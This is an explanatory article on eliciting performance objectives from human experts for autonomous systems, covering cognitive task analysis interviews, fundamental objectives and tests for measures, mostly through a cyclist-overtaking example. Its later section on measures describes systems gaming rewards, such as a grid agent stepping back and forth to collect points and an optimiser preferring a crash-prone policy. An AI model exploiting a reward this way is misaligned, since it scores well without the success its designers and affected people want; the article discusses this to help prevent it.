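# Eliciting performance objectives from experts for learning-enabled autonomous systems

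## What a performance objective is and why experts are asked for it

A performance objective is a numerical statement of what counts as good behaviour in a task. A machine that learns or computes its own behaviour needs one because it searches for the behaviour that scores highest. The people who know best what good behaviour is, such as pilots, medics, ship surveyors and drivers, often rely on trained judgement and have never written their standards down. Eliciting a performance objective means drawing out those standards and expressing them as numbers the machine can use.

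Suppose two drivers come up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. One waits twenty seconds for a clear view, then pulls well into the other lane and leaves a gap of 150 centimetres. The other passes without waiting and leaves 90 centimetres. Experienced drivers who saw both passes would hardly disagree about which was better. They could give reasons for their judgment, but not a formula for how many seconds of waiting a centimetre of gap is worth.

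Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put a version of this case to 18 specialists in automated vehicles. The cyclist rides at half the car's speed, a double yellow line forbids crossing, the opposite lane is empty and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Only one interviewee, a legal specialist, said outright that the car should stay behind. Several thought it should pass despite the line, and cited safety, comfort and traffic flow without ranking them. Specialists used safety to support both choices. One expected the car to stay behind to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another wanted it to pass because a slow car disrupts the traffic around it. The interviewees were mostly researchers and consultants, not working drivers, and they were asked what the car would do, so they offered opinions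 about what it should do unprompted. The interviews are therefore better evidence that experts have reasons but no formula for weighing them than that experts agree.

### The terms, in one overtaking manoeuvre

A *learning-enabled autonomous system* acts without step-by-step human command and has at least one machine-learned part. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) distinguishes end-to-end designs, where a learned network turns sensor input directly into steering and torque, from modular ones, where perception software builds a model of the road and a separate planner picks the path. Both designs need an objective. The planner's objective is usually called a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

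The system's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as whether to pull out or hold back when a cyclist is thirty metres ahead and the other lane is empty. A *trajectory* is the record of one run, with its situations and actions in order, such as the approach to the cyclist, the pass and the return to the lane.

A *fundamental objective* is something people want for its own sake in the task, such as an unhurt cyclist or a passenger who arrives on time. A *measure* is a quantity computed from the system's behaviour that stands for a fundamental objective. Here the smallest gap in centimetres could stand for the cyclist's safety, and the seconds spent waiting could stand for the passenger's time. A *weight* is a number that sets how much one measure counts against the others. A *utility function* combines the measures of a whole run into one score, with higher being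 better. A *reward function* gives a score at each step, and the learning system trains to maximise the total over a run. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats reward as a signal that a designer uses to convey preferences about whole histories to a separate learning agent.

A *specification* is a set of written, checkable requirements that a system must meet. Spain's rule that drivers leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist is one such requirement. A gap of 1.4 metres fails it, and gaps of 1.5 and 2.5 metres meet it equally well. A utility function can also rank one of the two lawful gaps above the other.

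The *expert* is the practitioner whose judgement determines what counts as good performance. The *analyst* runs the elicitation and turns the expert's answers into numbers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division of labour in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial from rewards. There, the domain expert knows the task but usually cannot write a reward function, so the reinforcement learning practitioner who can write one has to work from the expert's preferences.

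### How a score ranks policies

Write τ for a trajectory, x₁(τ) to xₙ(τ) for its measures and w₁ to wₙ for their weights. The commonest utility function is a weighted sum:

G(τ) = w₁x₁(τ) + … + wₙxₙ(τ)

A policy π produces different trajectories on different days because traffic varies. Its score is the average of G over those trajectories, J(π) = E[G(τ)], and policy A ranks above policy B exactly when J(A) > J(B). If the designer uses a reward function R, G(τ) is the sum of R over the steps of the run, and the ranking works the same way. The weighted sum is a convention and can be the wrong form, for instance when a trip succeeds only if the car both arrives and hits nothing.

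For the cyclist, an analyst could measure the seconds of waiting and the centimetres by which the gap falls short of 150. Both are undesirable, so both count negatively. The patient pass scores −20 times the weight on a second, and the tight pass scores −60 times the weight on a centimetre. The patient pass therefore scores higher whenever the weight on a centimetre is more than a third of the weight on a second. From the drivers' verdict, the analyst learns only that this condition holds. Many different weights satisfy it, so the analyst needs many such verdicts or a different sort of question.

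Averaging scores builds in an attitude to risk that may be unintended. In an example that Muslimani and colleagues use, a successful drive scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Although the crash penalty is five times the reward for success, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an optimiser would choose it over staying parked. Driving scores better than parking until the crash rate reaches one trip in six. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write that even a perfect optimisation algorithm is "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing". They found comparable faults in most of the published driving rewards they could check.

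The cyclist case has already produced a result of this kind. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) used scoring functions they wrote themselves to rate four trajectories on behalf of a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker. The trajectories were passing with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but other weights changed the order. The formulas suggest that this is partly because each score is averaged over time, and a close pass is brief while following lasts longer. The penalty for closeness is also mild. If distances are in metres, a car one metre inside the cyclist's comfort distance keeps 82 per cent of the safety score at that instant. The equal weights were not based on the judgement of experienced drivers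 or cyclists, and an optimiser using that score would choose the small-gap pass.

### Why the objective is not already written down

The traffic code is an obvious source of a performance objective for overtaking cyclists, but a minimum gap does not capture everything that makes a pass feel dangerous to them. *Driver Behavior When Overtaking Cyclists Riding in Different Group Configurations* (Pérez-Zuriaga, Moll and colleagues, 2021) reports legal minimum gaps from 1 metre in some US states to 1.5 metres in Spain. Most do not vary with speed, though Queensland advises 1 metre below 60 km/h and 1.5 metres above. The rules also tend not to specify whether the gap is measured from bodywork to bicycle or from wing mirror to handlebar. In an earlier Spanish study that the paper cites, 9 per cent of passes broke the 1.5-metre rule by the first measure and 36 per cent by the second. Other work it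 reviews found that cyclists' sense of danger is more closely related to gap, speed and vehicle type together than to gap alone.

Records of what drivers do cannot replace asking experts for an objective. In the passes that *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) analyses, the average gap was 169 centimetres, but a third of drivers came closer than five feet (152 centimetres), and the closest left 88 centimetres. A system that copied these drivers would copy the close passes too. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of rare and difficult driving scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, compares 19 entries to a prediction contest. How closely an entry matched the logged drive correlated only mildly with its score on a measure built from trained raters' judgements.

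So somebody has to construct the objective, and Knox and colleagues describe four challenges in doing it. They write about driving but expect the same challenges in other tasks, especially physical ones. The first is that utility depends on many attributes: progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Each has to be quantified, and the resulting numbers, which are in different units, have to be combined. Leaving an attribute out gives it zero weight.

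The performance objective also depends on many stakeholders. The passenger, the cyclist, the driver stuck behind, the manufacturer and the regulator all have a stake in how the car passes, and the balance between their interests varies by region and even by how the same car is being used. An expert driver's standard should be treated as only one input to that balance.

The biggest challenge for elicitation is evaluating a utility function. As of 2021, Knox and colleagues could find no rigorous way to measure how well a utility function matches stakeholders' interests, or how much better one function is than another. Designers trained a system, watched it and adjusted the numbers. Muslimani and colleagues have since built a coefficient that measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, and it helped 11 practitioners choose better rewards in a small test problem.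 But somebody must elicit that person's ranking first, and the coefficient cannot determine whose ranking to use. Most practitioners still work by trial and error, according to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026).

The remaining challenge is that designers are tempted to add rewards for behaviour that usually helps, a practice called *reward shaping*. They do this because much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at its end, so a learning system gets little feedback along the way. Some published driving rewards include a bonus for keeping near the centre of the lane or a penalty for overlapping the oncoming lane. Either one would lower the score of the patient driver, who crossed over to give the cyclist room. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Analysts should expect the same problem in interviews,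 because a practitioner asked about good driving will naturally describe technique rather than outcomes.

### What experts know and cannot say

In 1966 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. He called such knowledge tacit. A *tacit standard* is one that an expert applies reliably but cannot fully put into words.

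Waymo's rating scheme puts such standards in writing but still relies on raters' judgement. Each candidate trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. By these deductions alone, an unsafe moment counts the same as one needless braking plus one hesitation. Raters can deduct more, at their discretion, when a trajectory has several faults.

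Experts are still worth asking. *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* (2018) points out that people, unlike weather systems or aircraft, can answer questions about what lies behind their behaviour. They can also often judge behaviour that they cannot define. Ellis and colleagues note that giving feedback on behaviour is often easier than defining the behaviour one wants, and Knox and colleagues think that picking the better of two trajectories is sometimes easy even when scoring each one consistently is hard.

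### Eliciting facts and eliciting objectives

"Expert elicitation" can mean asking experts to estimate an unknown fact or asking them to state an objective. An engineer may, for example, have to estimate how often a new brake valve will fail. After some years the maintenance records will show the actual rate, and the analyst can score the estimate against it. The analyst can also test engineers beforehand on similar questions with known answers. Performance objectives for machines can't be checked this way, because they depend on judgments such as how many seconds of delay a wider gap is worth, which no record will ever show.

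A single decision often involves both jobs. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) describes a radar that looks for slow-moving targets on the ground. Raising its detection threshold reduces both false alarms and true detections. Tests can establish how many of each the radar produces at a given threshold, but somebody has to judge which mix is preferable, and according to the report there is "no pure solution".

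An analyst should split such questions into their parts before asking them. "How close is too close?" combines two questions: how likely a crash is at 90 centimetres, which accident data can answer better than a driver can, and how much delay is worth accepting to make a crash less likely. A driver who insists on two metres because they overestimate the danger may still weigh delay against safety in an ordinary way.

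Some answers are better than others, even without an answer key. An expert can reveal a problem by contradicting an earlier answer or objecting to the behaviour that the elicited weights produce, and colleagues can reveal one by disagreeing. These checks are weaker than comparison with the truth, but they are the ones available.

### The steps of the task

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) describe the core steps of building a performance objective, which are to derive measures from the task's aims, drop the redundant ones, and then fit the weights. Eliciting an objective from real experts takes a few more steps, because experts tire and disagree.

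1. Choose the experts, and draw out their standards in interviews and from examples of good and bad runs.
2. Ask why each stated aim matters until the answers reach fundamental objectives. In Shi and Knox's driving example, "avoid traffic" comes down to saving time.
3. Find at least one measure for each fundamental objective, and remove measures that count the same thing twice.
4. Obtain the weights. The analyst can ask for them directly, or use *comparison queries*, questions that show an expert two behaviours or designs and ask which is better. Working back from those answers to weights takes a *response model*, an assumption about how an expert's answers depend on the expert's true utility function, errors included.
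5. Deal with answers that conflict, whether they come from one expert or from several.
6. Test the utility function on judgements that played no part in fitting it, before any training starts.
7. Train the system, show the experts what it does, and go back to the measures or the weights if they object.

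## Choosing experts and drawing out their standards in interviews

Besides the people who do a task, analysts can interview others who know things that those people do not. Instructors are practised at explaining the work. Examiners regularly decide which performances are good enough, which is close to the judgement an analyst wants. People affected by the work see consequences that the operator may never see. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, advises analysts to interview the "clients" of a practitioner's work as well. A weather forecaster's clients include aviators, and Hoffman's questions for clients include what characterises a good provider. When a car overtakes a cyclist, the car's passenger is a client in this sense, and the cyclist has at least as much at stake.

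When people disagree about what is at stake, the analyst should consult a wider range of experts. Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, assembled two panels from military operations, foreign policy, non-governmental organisations and industry. Participants ranked the actions a weapon system could take on detecting a threat, such as warning the soldiers, asking permission to fire or firing by itself. They then discussed which values each option threatened or promoted, and ranked the options again. The discussion changed how acceptable they found the options, so an analyst who wants each expert's own standard should collect it before the group meets.

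Someone who knows the machine may not know the task. Suryana and colleagues chose their specialists by publications, affiliations and referrals. This suited their aim of collecting reasons that should inform a car's decisions, but it doesn't show that the specialists drive well.

### Evidence that someone is an expert

Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, warn that organisations often equate expertise with rank and length of service, though neither tracks performance as well as one would like. Convenience also distorts the choice of experts, because senior people are busy and quiet people may dislike long interviews. Hoffman suggests combining career histories, colleagues' ratings and records of performance.

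Hours in a career history should be counted only if they were spent on the task itself. A common threshold for expertise is 10,000 hours, but the most senior forecasters in one of Hoffman's projects had 40,000 to 50,000, so the threshold has to suit the field. Hoffman halves the hours people report because they spend much of their working time on other things. A driver who reports ten years at 40 hours a week and 40 weeks a year has 16,000 hours, or 8,000 after halving. For the cyclist problem, a rural bus driver with fewer hours may still be a better choice than a lorry driver whose hours were on motorways.

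Colleagues can say whom they go to for advice and whose results they trust. In one organisation that Hoffman cites, the person colleagues consulted most was not the one who had been there longest. Rating workmates is awkward, so he suggests that the interviewer not know who is being rated.

Choosing experts by their performance records needs more care here than in most settings, because any ranking already assumes a definition of good performance. An analyst who picked the most punctual bus drivers, for example, might favour those least willing to wait behind a cyclist, and the elicited objective would reflect that preference. It is safer to use records to exclude drivers who have had avoidable crashes, then choose among the rest on other grounds.

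### Why a plain question fails

Even a well-chosen expert will give an incomplete answer to "What makes a good pass?", because the steps of a skill become automatic with practice and people lose conscious access to them. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, measured how much experts leave out when they teach. They filmed three colorectal surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An analyst then interviewed them using *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods for finding the judgements and cues behind skilled work, and turned the results into checklists of essential steps and decisions.

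On film, the most thorough of the three surgeons explained how to do 50 per cent of the steps and mentioned 43 per cent of the decisions. The other two explained 30 and 26 per cent of the steps, and mentioned 25 and 38 per cent of the decisions. The checklists included decisions about how hard a surgeon can push without causing harm and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure, which contain standards that an objective would need.

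*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar result for cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and compared their teaching with a 46-step list that also drew on interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. In later interviews, they described 44 per cent of the steps unprompted and 66 per cent when prompted.

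Both studies are very small, but they are good evidence that a fluent, willing expert can leave out half of what matters. The true share may be larger, because both studies measured omissions against lists drawn from experts' own interviews, and a step that every surgeon left out would not be on the list. The figures also concern procedures, and experts may not leave out the same share of their objectives.

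Experts also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. A driver may not mention that a car should avoid hitting cyclists, but the objective still needs to include it. Experts also stop noticing some unmet needs because they have adapted to them. According to *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy*, an interview study of kidney surgery, surgeons may not notice that they lack a piece of information once they have learned to work without it.

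People can also sincerely give a plausible reason that did not cause their choice. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. Similarly, a driver may say she waited because of a bend when she always waits on that road. The analyst should treat her reason as a hypothesis and check whether her answer changes without the bend.

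### The critical decision method

In the *critical decision method*, the interviewer asks about one incident the expert remembers instead of asking general questions. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed the method in a project with fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to the page *Critical Decision Method* on Klein's website. An interview about overtaking would run as follows.

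1. *Recall a hard incident.* The analyst asks for a pass in which the driver's judgement made a difference. Klein and MacGregor point out that expertise often shows only at the edges of a field, since most trained people can handle routine cases.
2. *Build the timeline.* The driver tells the story, and the analyst writes down the events in order, reads them back and asks for corrections.
3. *Probe each decision.* The analyst asks what the driver noticed, what it meant, what the driver was trying to achieve and which other actions seemed possible. For an objective, the analyst should also ask what would have been bad about each rejected action, and for whom.
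4. *Vary the facts.* The analyst changes one detail at a time, such as the weather or the car behind, and asks whether the driver would still have made the same choice.

The third step contributes the most to the objective. When a driver explains why she rejected an action, she names an outcome she wanted to avoid, and the rejected action and the one she took can later serve as a comparison query. The fourth step can show which considerations matter and roughly where one starts to outweigh another. But the answers are about imagined cases, so they are less reliable than the story itself.

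On its own, the method tends to yield cues, which indicate what the system should look for, rather than objectives, which specify the outcomes it should prefer. For example, *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* reports interviews with 30 experienced firefighters in the UK and Nigeria that produced 41 cues of five types.

Militello (2026) says in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* that exploring one incident can take up to two hours and that interviewers need practice. The analysis takes much longer. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of focused expertise, and their own small study took about 30 hours in all.

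There is some evidence that the accounts are stable. Militello cites work in which people reported incidents the same way three and five months after a first interview, and another study in which independent nurses judged the findings accurate and useful. But consistency doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since a person can repeat a mistaken one just as consistently.

A stronger test is whether material from the interviews separates experts from novices. Militello worked with a children's hospital on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors easily miss. Fourteen interviews with doctors produced 23 incidents, which the team turned into simulated cases. Eighteen doctors then worked through three sepsis cases each. The experts' odds of recognising sepsis were 2.6 times the novices'. Militello counts this result as support, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from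 0.5 to 13.8, which is too wide to show that experts did better.

### Applied cognitive task analysis

Militello led the development of *applied cognitive task analysis*, a simpler set of interviews for US Navy instructors without training in psychology. Analysts can use its three parts separately.

In the *task diagram*, the expert breaks the task into three to six steps and marks the ones that need difficult thinking. This usually takes 20 minutes or less and shows the analyst where to spend the remaining time. For overtaking, a driver might list following the car ahead, deciding to pass, pulling out, and returning to the lane, and mark the decision as the hard part.

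In a *knowledge audit*, the interviewer collects short examples instead of one long story. Hoffman's version includes questions about times when the expert noticed something others missed, improvised, or trusted their own judgement over the equipment. The last question is especially useful for defining an objective, because it can reveal where an official indicator doesn't match good performance. The examples are quick to collect, but *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* cautions that they are subjective and may be inaccurate.

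In a *simulation interview*, the analyst gives the expert an incident to work through, either on paper or in a simulator. The analyst then asks about each major event, including the cues the expert used and the mistakes a less experienced person might make. Every expert can face the same incident, so their answers are easier to compare than memories of different incidents. However, the analyst must build a scenario realistic enough to require the expert's skill.

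Militello tested the set of interview methods with 23 graduate students who were new to them. After a six-hour workshop, the students interviewed firefighters or Navy electronic-warfare technicians and obtained material that raters found relevant and specific to the job. This shows that beginners can use the interviews, but not that they find everything important. The standard questions concern skill more than value, so an analyst building an objective has to keep adding "Why does that matter?"

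### Thinking aloud and commenting on recordings

An expert can instead talk while doing the task. *Thinking aloud* captures what the expert is attending to at each moment and does not rely on memory. For example, it can show that a driver looked at the cyclist's wheel before looking at the oncoming lane. But it cannot recover steps that have become automatic, as the surgeons' omissions show. An experienced typist also needs seven to ten hours to transcribe one hour of recording, not counting the time to code it. Hoffman considers thinking aloud one of the least efficient ways to learn what practitioners know if the analyst codes every statement. It is best used on difficult cases, which force experts to reason more deliberately. In real traffic, talking may also distract the driver.

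Experts can comment on a recording of a run, so that they don't have to talk while performing the task. The expert who performed the run can review it, or a second expert can explain or criticise it. This gets closer to an objective than thinking aloud does, because a viewer who says "too close there" has evaluated a specific moment in the trajectory. The analyst can then ask what made it too close. Experts can also comment on recordings of the autonomous system, including mistakes that no experienced driver would make.

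The method needs good recordings, but a video leaves out what the operator felt through the seat and steering wheel. Viewers who know how a run ended may also judge it by its outcome, so the analyst should pause the recording before the ending and ask them to judge the run.

Researchers can interview many experts after they work through the same simulation. Militello, Salwei and colleagues, in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, describe a study in which 102 anaesthesiologists worked through four simulated emergencies and then explained their decisions. One practical difficulty was keeping the interviews consistent across a large, scattered team.

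### How many experts to interview

Sullivan and colleagues chose three surgeons because work in other fields suggested that two to five experts are enough, but they did not know whether that holds for surgery. The cricothyrotomy figures allow a rough check. If each prompted expert describes 66 per cent of the steps, and the experts' omissions are independent, two experts together would miss about 12 per cent and three about 4 per cent. These estimates are optimistic, because experts with the same training are likely to leave out the same steps.

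A more cautious rule is to continue until further interviews add nothing new, a point researchers call *saturation*. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* follows this rule, typically with more than 15 experts, and allows three to six months. Its interviewers also ask for examples of effective and ineffective performance, which are well suited to defining an objective. For a machine that affects several groups, the analyst should look for saturation within each group, because agreement among drivers, for example, doesn't show what cyclists would add.

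### What ship surveyors said and did

Interviews alone may not be enough, even when an organisation does many. In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) studied surveyors at DNV, which inspects ships and issues the certificates they need to sail. DNV was replacing the software its roughly 1,000 surveyors use. Its developers had already held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and tested features with them every two or three months. The researchers interviewed three surveyors, four developers and two managers. They also spent more than 80 hours accompanying seven surveyors at work, climbing cranes and crawling through storage tanks.

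The surveyors described their work significantly differently from how they did it. In interviews they simplified the job and left out details, whereas on board they could point to the situation in front of them and explain more. Within minutes of boarding, one surveyor decided without prompting from a checklist to check every explosion-proof light, and he found numerous faults. He attributed the decision to experience and small pieces of information, and said, "I get this gut feeling." The clues surveyors used included fresh paint, an untidy deck and signs of stress in the crew.

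Surveyors also spent a lot of time building good relations with the captain and crew, who open hatches and stop other work for an inspection. They regarded this as informal and irrelevant to the developers, and left it out. The same omission could lead an analyst eliciting an inspection robot's objective to miss the value of not disrupting the crew. A robot that scored points for completing a checklist would also gain nothing from following a suspicion to the most serious fault.

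The study concerned software requirements, and the researchers did not count how often words and actions differed. Their presence may also have changed what the surveyors did. Still, surveyors and managers largely confirmed the findings, and a large workshop and repeated tests had not removed the gaps. Watching the work for a few days before the interviews seems worthwhile, because the analyst can then ask about things the expert would not think to mention.

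### What racing drivers could explain

Racing, by contrast, already has a clear main objective, a short lap time. Werner, Oberhuber and Betz (2024), in *Accelerating Autonomy*, interviewed 11 people to learn how professionals drive a car at its limit. Seven were race drivers, four were instructors and five were vehicle-dynamics experts, with some in more than one group. The researchers found the interviewees through personal recommendation. The interviewees had 2 to 48 years of experience, with an average of 20.

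The interview guide had 13 main questions, and the researchers revised it between interviews. They asked each expert to define the car's limit before offering a textbook definition, which is a good way to avoid influencing the answer. The interviews produced 14.5 hours of recordings and 306 pages of transcript, from which the researchers selected 370 quotations. They sorted the quotations into categories separately and then reconciled the results.

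Most answers were about cues and technique. Drivers listen for tyre squeal, feel the steering lose resistance when the front tyres slide, and notice when the car does not respond as expected. In the wet, they first reduce their inputs by 30 to 50 per cent, then search for grip again. They could describe a great deal, but they often attributed the abilities themselves to intuition based on experience.

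Interviews about technique can still reveal that a performance measure is wrong, even when they don't supply a better one. Drivers said that how much risk to take in the rain depends on the type of session and the team's strategy, so a single fixed weight on risk would be wrong. They also leave the ideal line on purpose when the next stretch of track allows it, and they use kerbs to shorten a corner or help the car turn. A reward function that penalised every departure from a planned line would discourage these techniques.

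Werner and colleagues did not check the answers against recordings of the same drivers' laps, so their study shows what experts say about driving at the limit rather than what they do. They also did not analyse drivers, instructors and engineers separately, as an analyst should if the groups might want different things.

### From an interview to candidate objectives

The following fragment is invented. A driving examiner is recalling a difficult pass on a hill:

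> "There was room, and most people would have gone. But she'd looked over her shoulder twice, so I reckoned there was a pothole coming and she'd need the road. I dropped back to give her space. The van behind was right up on me by then, and I didn't want him trying to pass us both. When it opened up I went, nice and smooth, and got in early enough that the chap coming down didn't have to brake."

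The analyst goes through the fragment phrase by phrase, separating outcomes from cues and techniques.

| The examiner's words | What they describe | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| "looked over her shoulder twice" | A cue | Notes it for the design of the system's perception, not for the objective |
| "dropped back to give her space" | A technique | Asks why. Candidates: the cyclist is unhurt; the cyclist does not feel threatened |
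| "didn't want him trying to pass us both" | An outcome to avoid | Adds a candidate: the car does not provoke others into dangerous driving |
| "nice and smooth" | A technique | Asks who benefits. Candidate: the passenger is comfortable |
| "didn't have to brake" | An outcome | Adds a candidate: oncoming traffic can continue undisturbed |
| Nothing about the law or arriving on time | Possible omissions | Asks about both directly |

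The analyst then asks what the examiner would have done without the van. If she says she would happily have waited another half mile, delay seems to matter to her mainly because it provokes the driver behind, and seconds spent waiting would be a poor measure of her concern. The passenger may care about those seconds for a different reason, so the analyst keeps both candidate measures and asks the passenger too.

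A list of standards drawn from one expert's story may be incomplete, and other experts may not share it. The analyst therefore shows the list to a second expert, but first asks for an incident of their own so that the first expert's wording does not influence their account. When experts keep making the same judgement but cannot explain it when asked, the analyst records the cases and leaves the standard to methods that learn from demonstrations.

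## Turning stated standards into measures

The driving examiner's story produced a list of things she wanted, such as a comfortable passenger and a van driver who stays behind her. Some of these are fundamental objectives, which matter for their own sake, while a *means objective* matters only because of what it leads to. A machine scored on a means objective will pursue it even when it no longer leads to anything useful, so the analyst has to separate the two kinds before choosing measures.

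### Asking why until the answers stop

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney's procedure is to ask an expert why each stated aim is important, then ask the same about each answer until the expert can only reply that it matters in itself. Shi and Knox base their first step on Keeney's 1992 book, and repeat the questions until the fundamental objectives account for every aim on the original list. The first three aims below come from Shi and Knox, and the last comes from the examiner. The answers are invented.

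| Stated aim | Why does that matter? | Fundamental objective |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic | "You sit there for twenty minutes." | Less time |
| Drive smoothly | "People get thrown about in the back." | Less passenger discomfort |
| Avoid tolls | "It's money for nothing." | Less cost |
| Keep the van from overtaking | "He'd meet someone coming the other way." | Fewer people hurt |

One aim can lead to several objectives. The examiner wanted the oncoming driver not to have to brake, and she might explain that braking delays him and that sudden braking causes crashes. "Obey the law" is harder to classify, because some drivers obey it as a means of avoiding fines and injuries, while for others, who would obey it even on an empty road at night, it is a fundamental objective.

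Asking why an objective matters could go on forever. A passenger wants to save time in order to reach a meeting, and wants to reach the meeting in order to keep a job. A chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* explains that the right stopping point depends on the decision, because an end in one decision can be a means in another. The car can affect the passenger's career only by arriving on time, so its designers can sensibly stop at saving time. A city planner deciding where to build roads might treat saving time as a means to employment.

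Three other questions, which *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) takes from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly, help to organise the answers. Asking "How can this objective be achieved?" leads from an objective back down to the means of achieving it. Asking "What do you mean by that?" helps to divide a vague objective into parts, and asking "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" helps to group the parts under a broader objective.

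*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that people left to themselves often miss up to half of the objectives they later accept as important, even in decisions that seriously affect them. Asking why the stated objectives matter cannot recover those that nobody mentioned, so after an expert finishes their own list, the analyst should show them objectives collected from other people and ask which ones belong on it.

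### Tests for a measure

Each fundamental objective now needs at least one measure. Some objectives have an obvious one, such as seconds for time. Others need a constructed scale, such as a passenger's rating from 1 to 10, or a *proxy*. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines a proxy as an indirect measure of the ultimate objective. The gap to the cyclist, for example, is a proxy for the cyclist's safety. Proxies make the later questions harder because they mix a question of fact with a question of value, as "How close is too close?" does.

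Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, ask for measures that are unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Four tests matter most when a machine will optimise the measure.

A measure must be something the system's designers can observe, and its definition must be precise enough for two people to get the same number. Passenger ratings are unavailable in a simulator without passengers. Knox and colleagues point out that surveys on real trips can be biased and disruptive, and suggest looking at whether passengers use the service again. "Near-crash" is not defined precisely enough. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* lists one definition that includes braking at 1.5 m/s² and another that includes braking at 0.4 m/s², so researchers can count different numbers of near-crashes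 in the same recordings. Hard braking in motor-vehicle research often means about 5 m/s², according to *Smartphone-Based Detection of Potentially Critical Cycling Manoeuvres for Proactive Cycling Safety Assessment*.

**Does the measure cover the objective?** Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, captures the discomfort of being thrown about. It misses the fear a passenger feels when the driver brakes safely but later than the passenger would like. Keeney gives a larger example in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review). People who set air pollution standards have usually focused on parts per million of each pollutant, although the public's concerns include health, visibility and jobs.

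**Does it count an outcome twice?** Knox and colleagues describe a reward function with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, so damage to the car in a collision is penalized twice. They suggest dividing the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs, then removing repairs from that penalty. Scoring a means objective as well as the end it serves also counts an outcome twice. *Asset Management*, in the oil industry magazine JPT, gives the example of a pipeline, where preventing accidents is a means of preventing deaths and environmental damage, so only the deaths and damage should be counted. Overlap does no harm when the analyst averages several noisy readings of one outcome and gives the average a single weight.

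**Is it hard to score well without real success?** Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes a grid task that gives a point for every step towards a goal. A system can collect points indefinitely by stepping away and back. Measuring the share of the route completed prevents this, but Knox and colleagues found another fault. A car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, and they much prefer the second service. California's miles per disengagement measures how far a test car goes before its safety driver takes over or the system switches off. Safety drivers who intervene less will raise the figure, and may cause more collisions.

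Because a system can exploit a single measure, Shi and Knox propose using several, chosen so that scoring well on all of them requires something close to real success. This works only if exploiting one measure lowers the score on another. For example, adding a measure of steps taken would stop the system on the grid from going back and forth, but adding a second measure of progress might not.

### Why peak acceleration is a poor measure of collisions

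Shi and Knox's driving example lists peak acceleration or jerk as the measure for "minimise collisions". This is reasonable for a collision with a wall, which stops a car abruptly. It fails for pedestrians and cyclists, the people most at risk from cars, because they are too light to slow a car down much.

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, recorded a speed of 39 mph just before the impact and 37 mph about 0.7 seconds after it. That is an average deceleration of about 1.2 m/s², gentler than ordinary braking at a traffic light. The peak deceleration must have been higher, but the sudden change in speed was still too small to set off the air bags.

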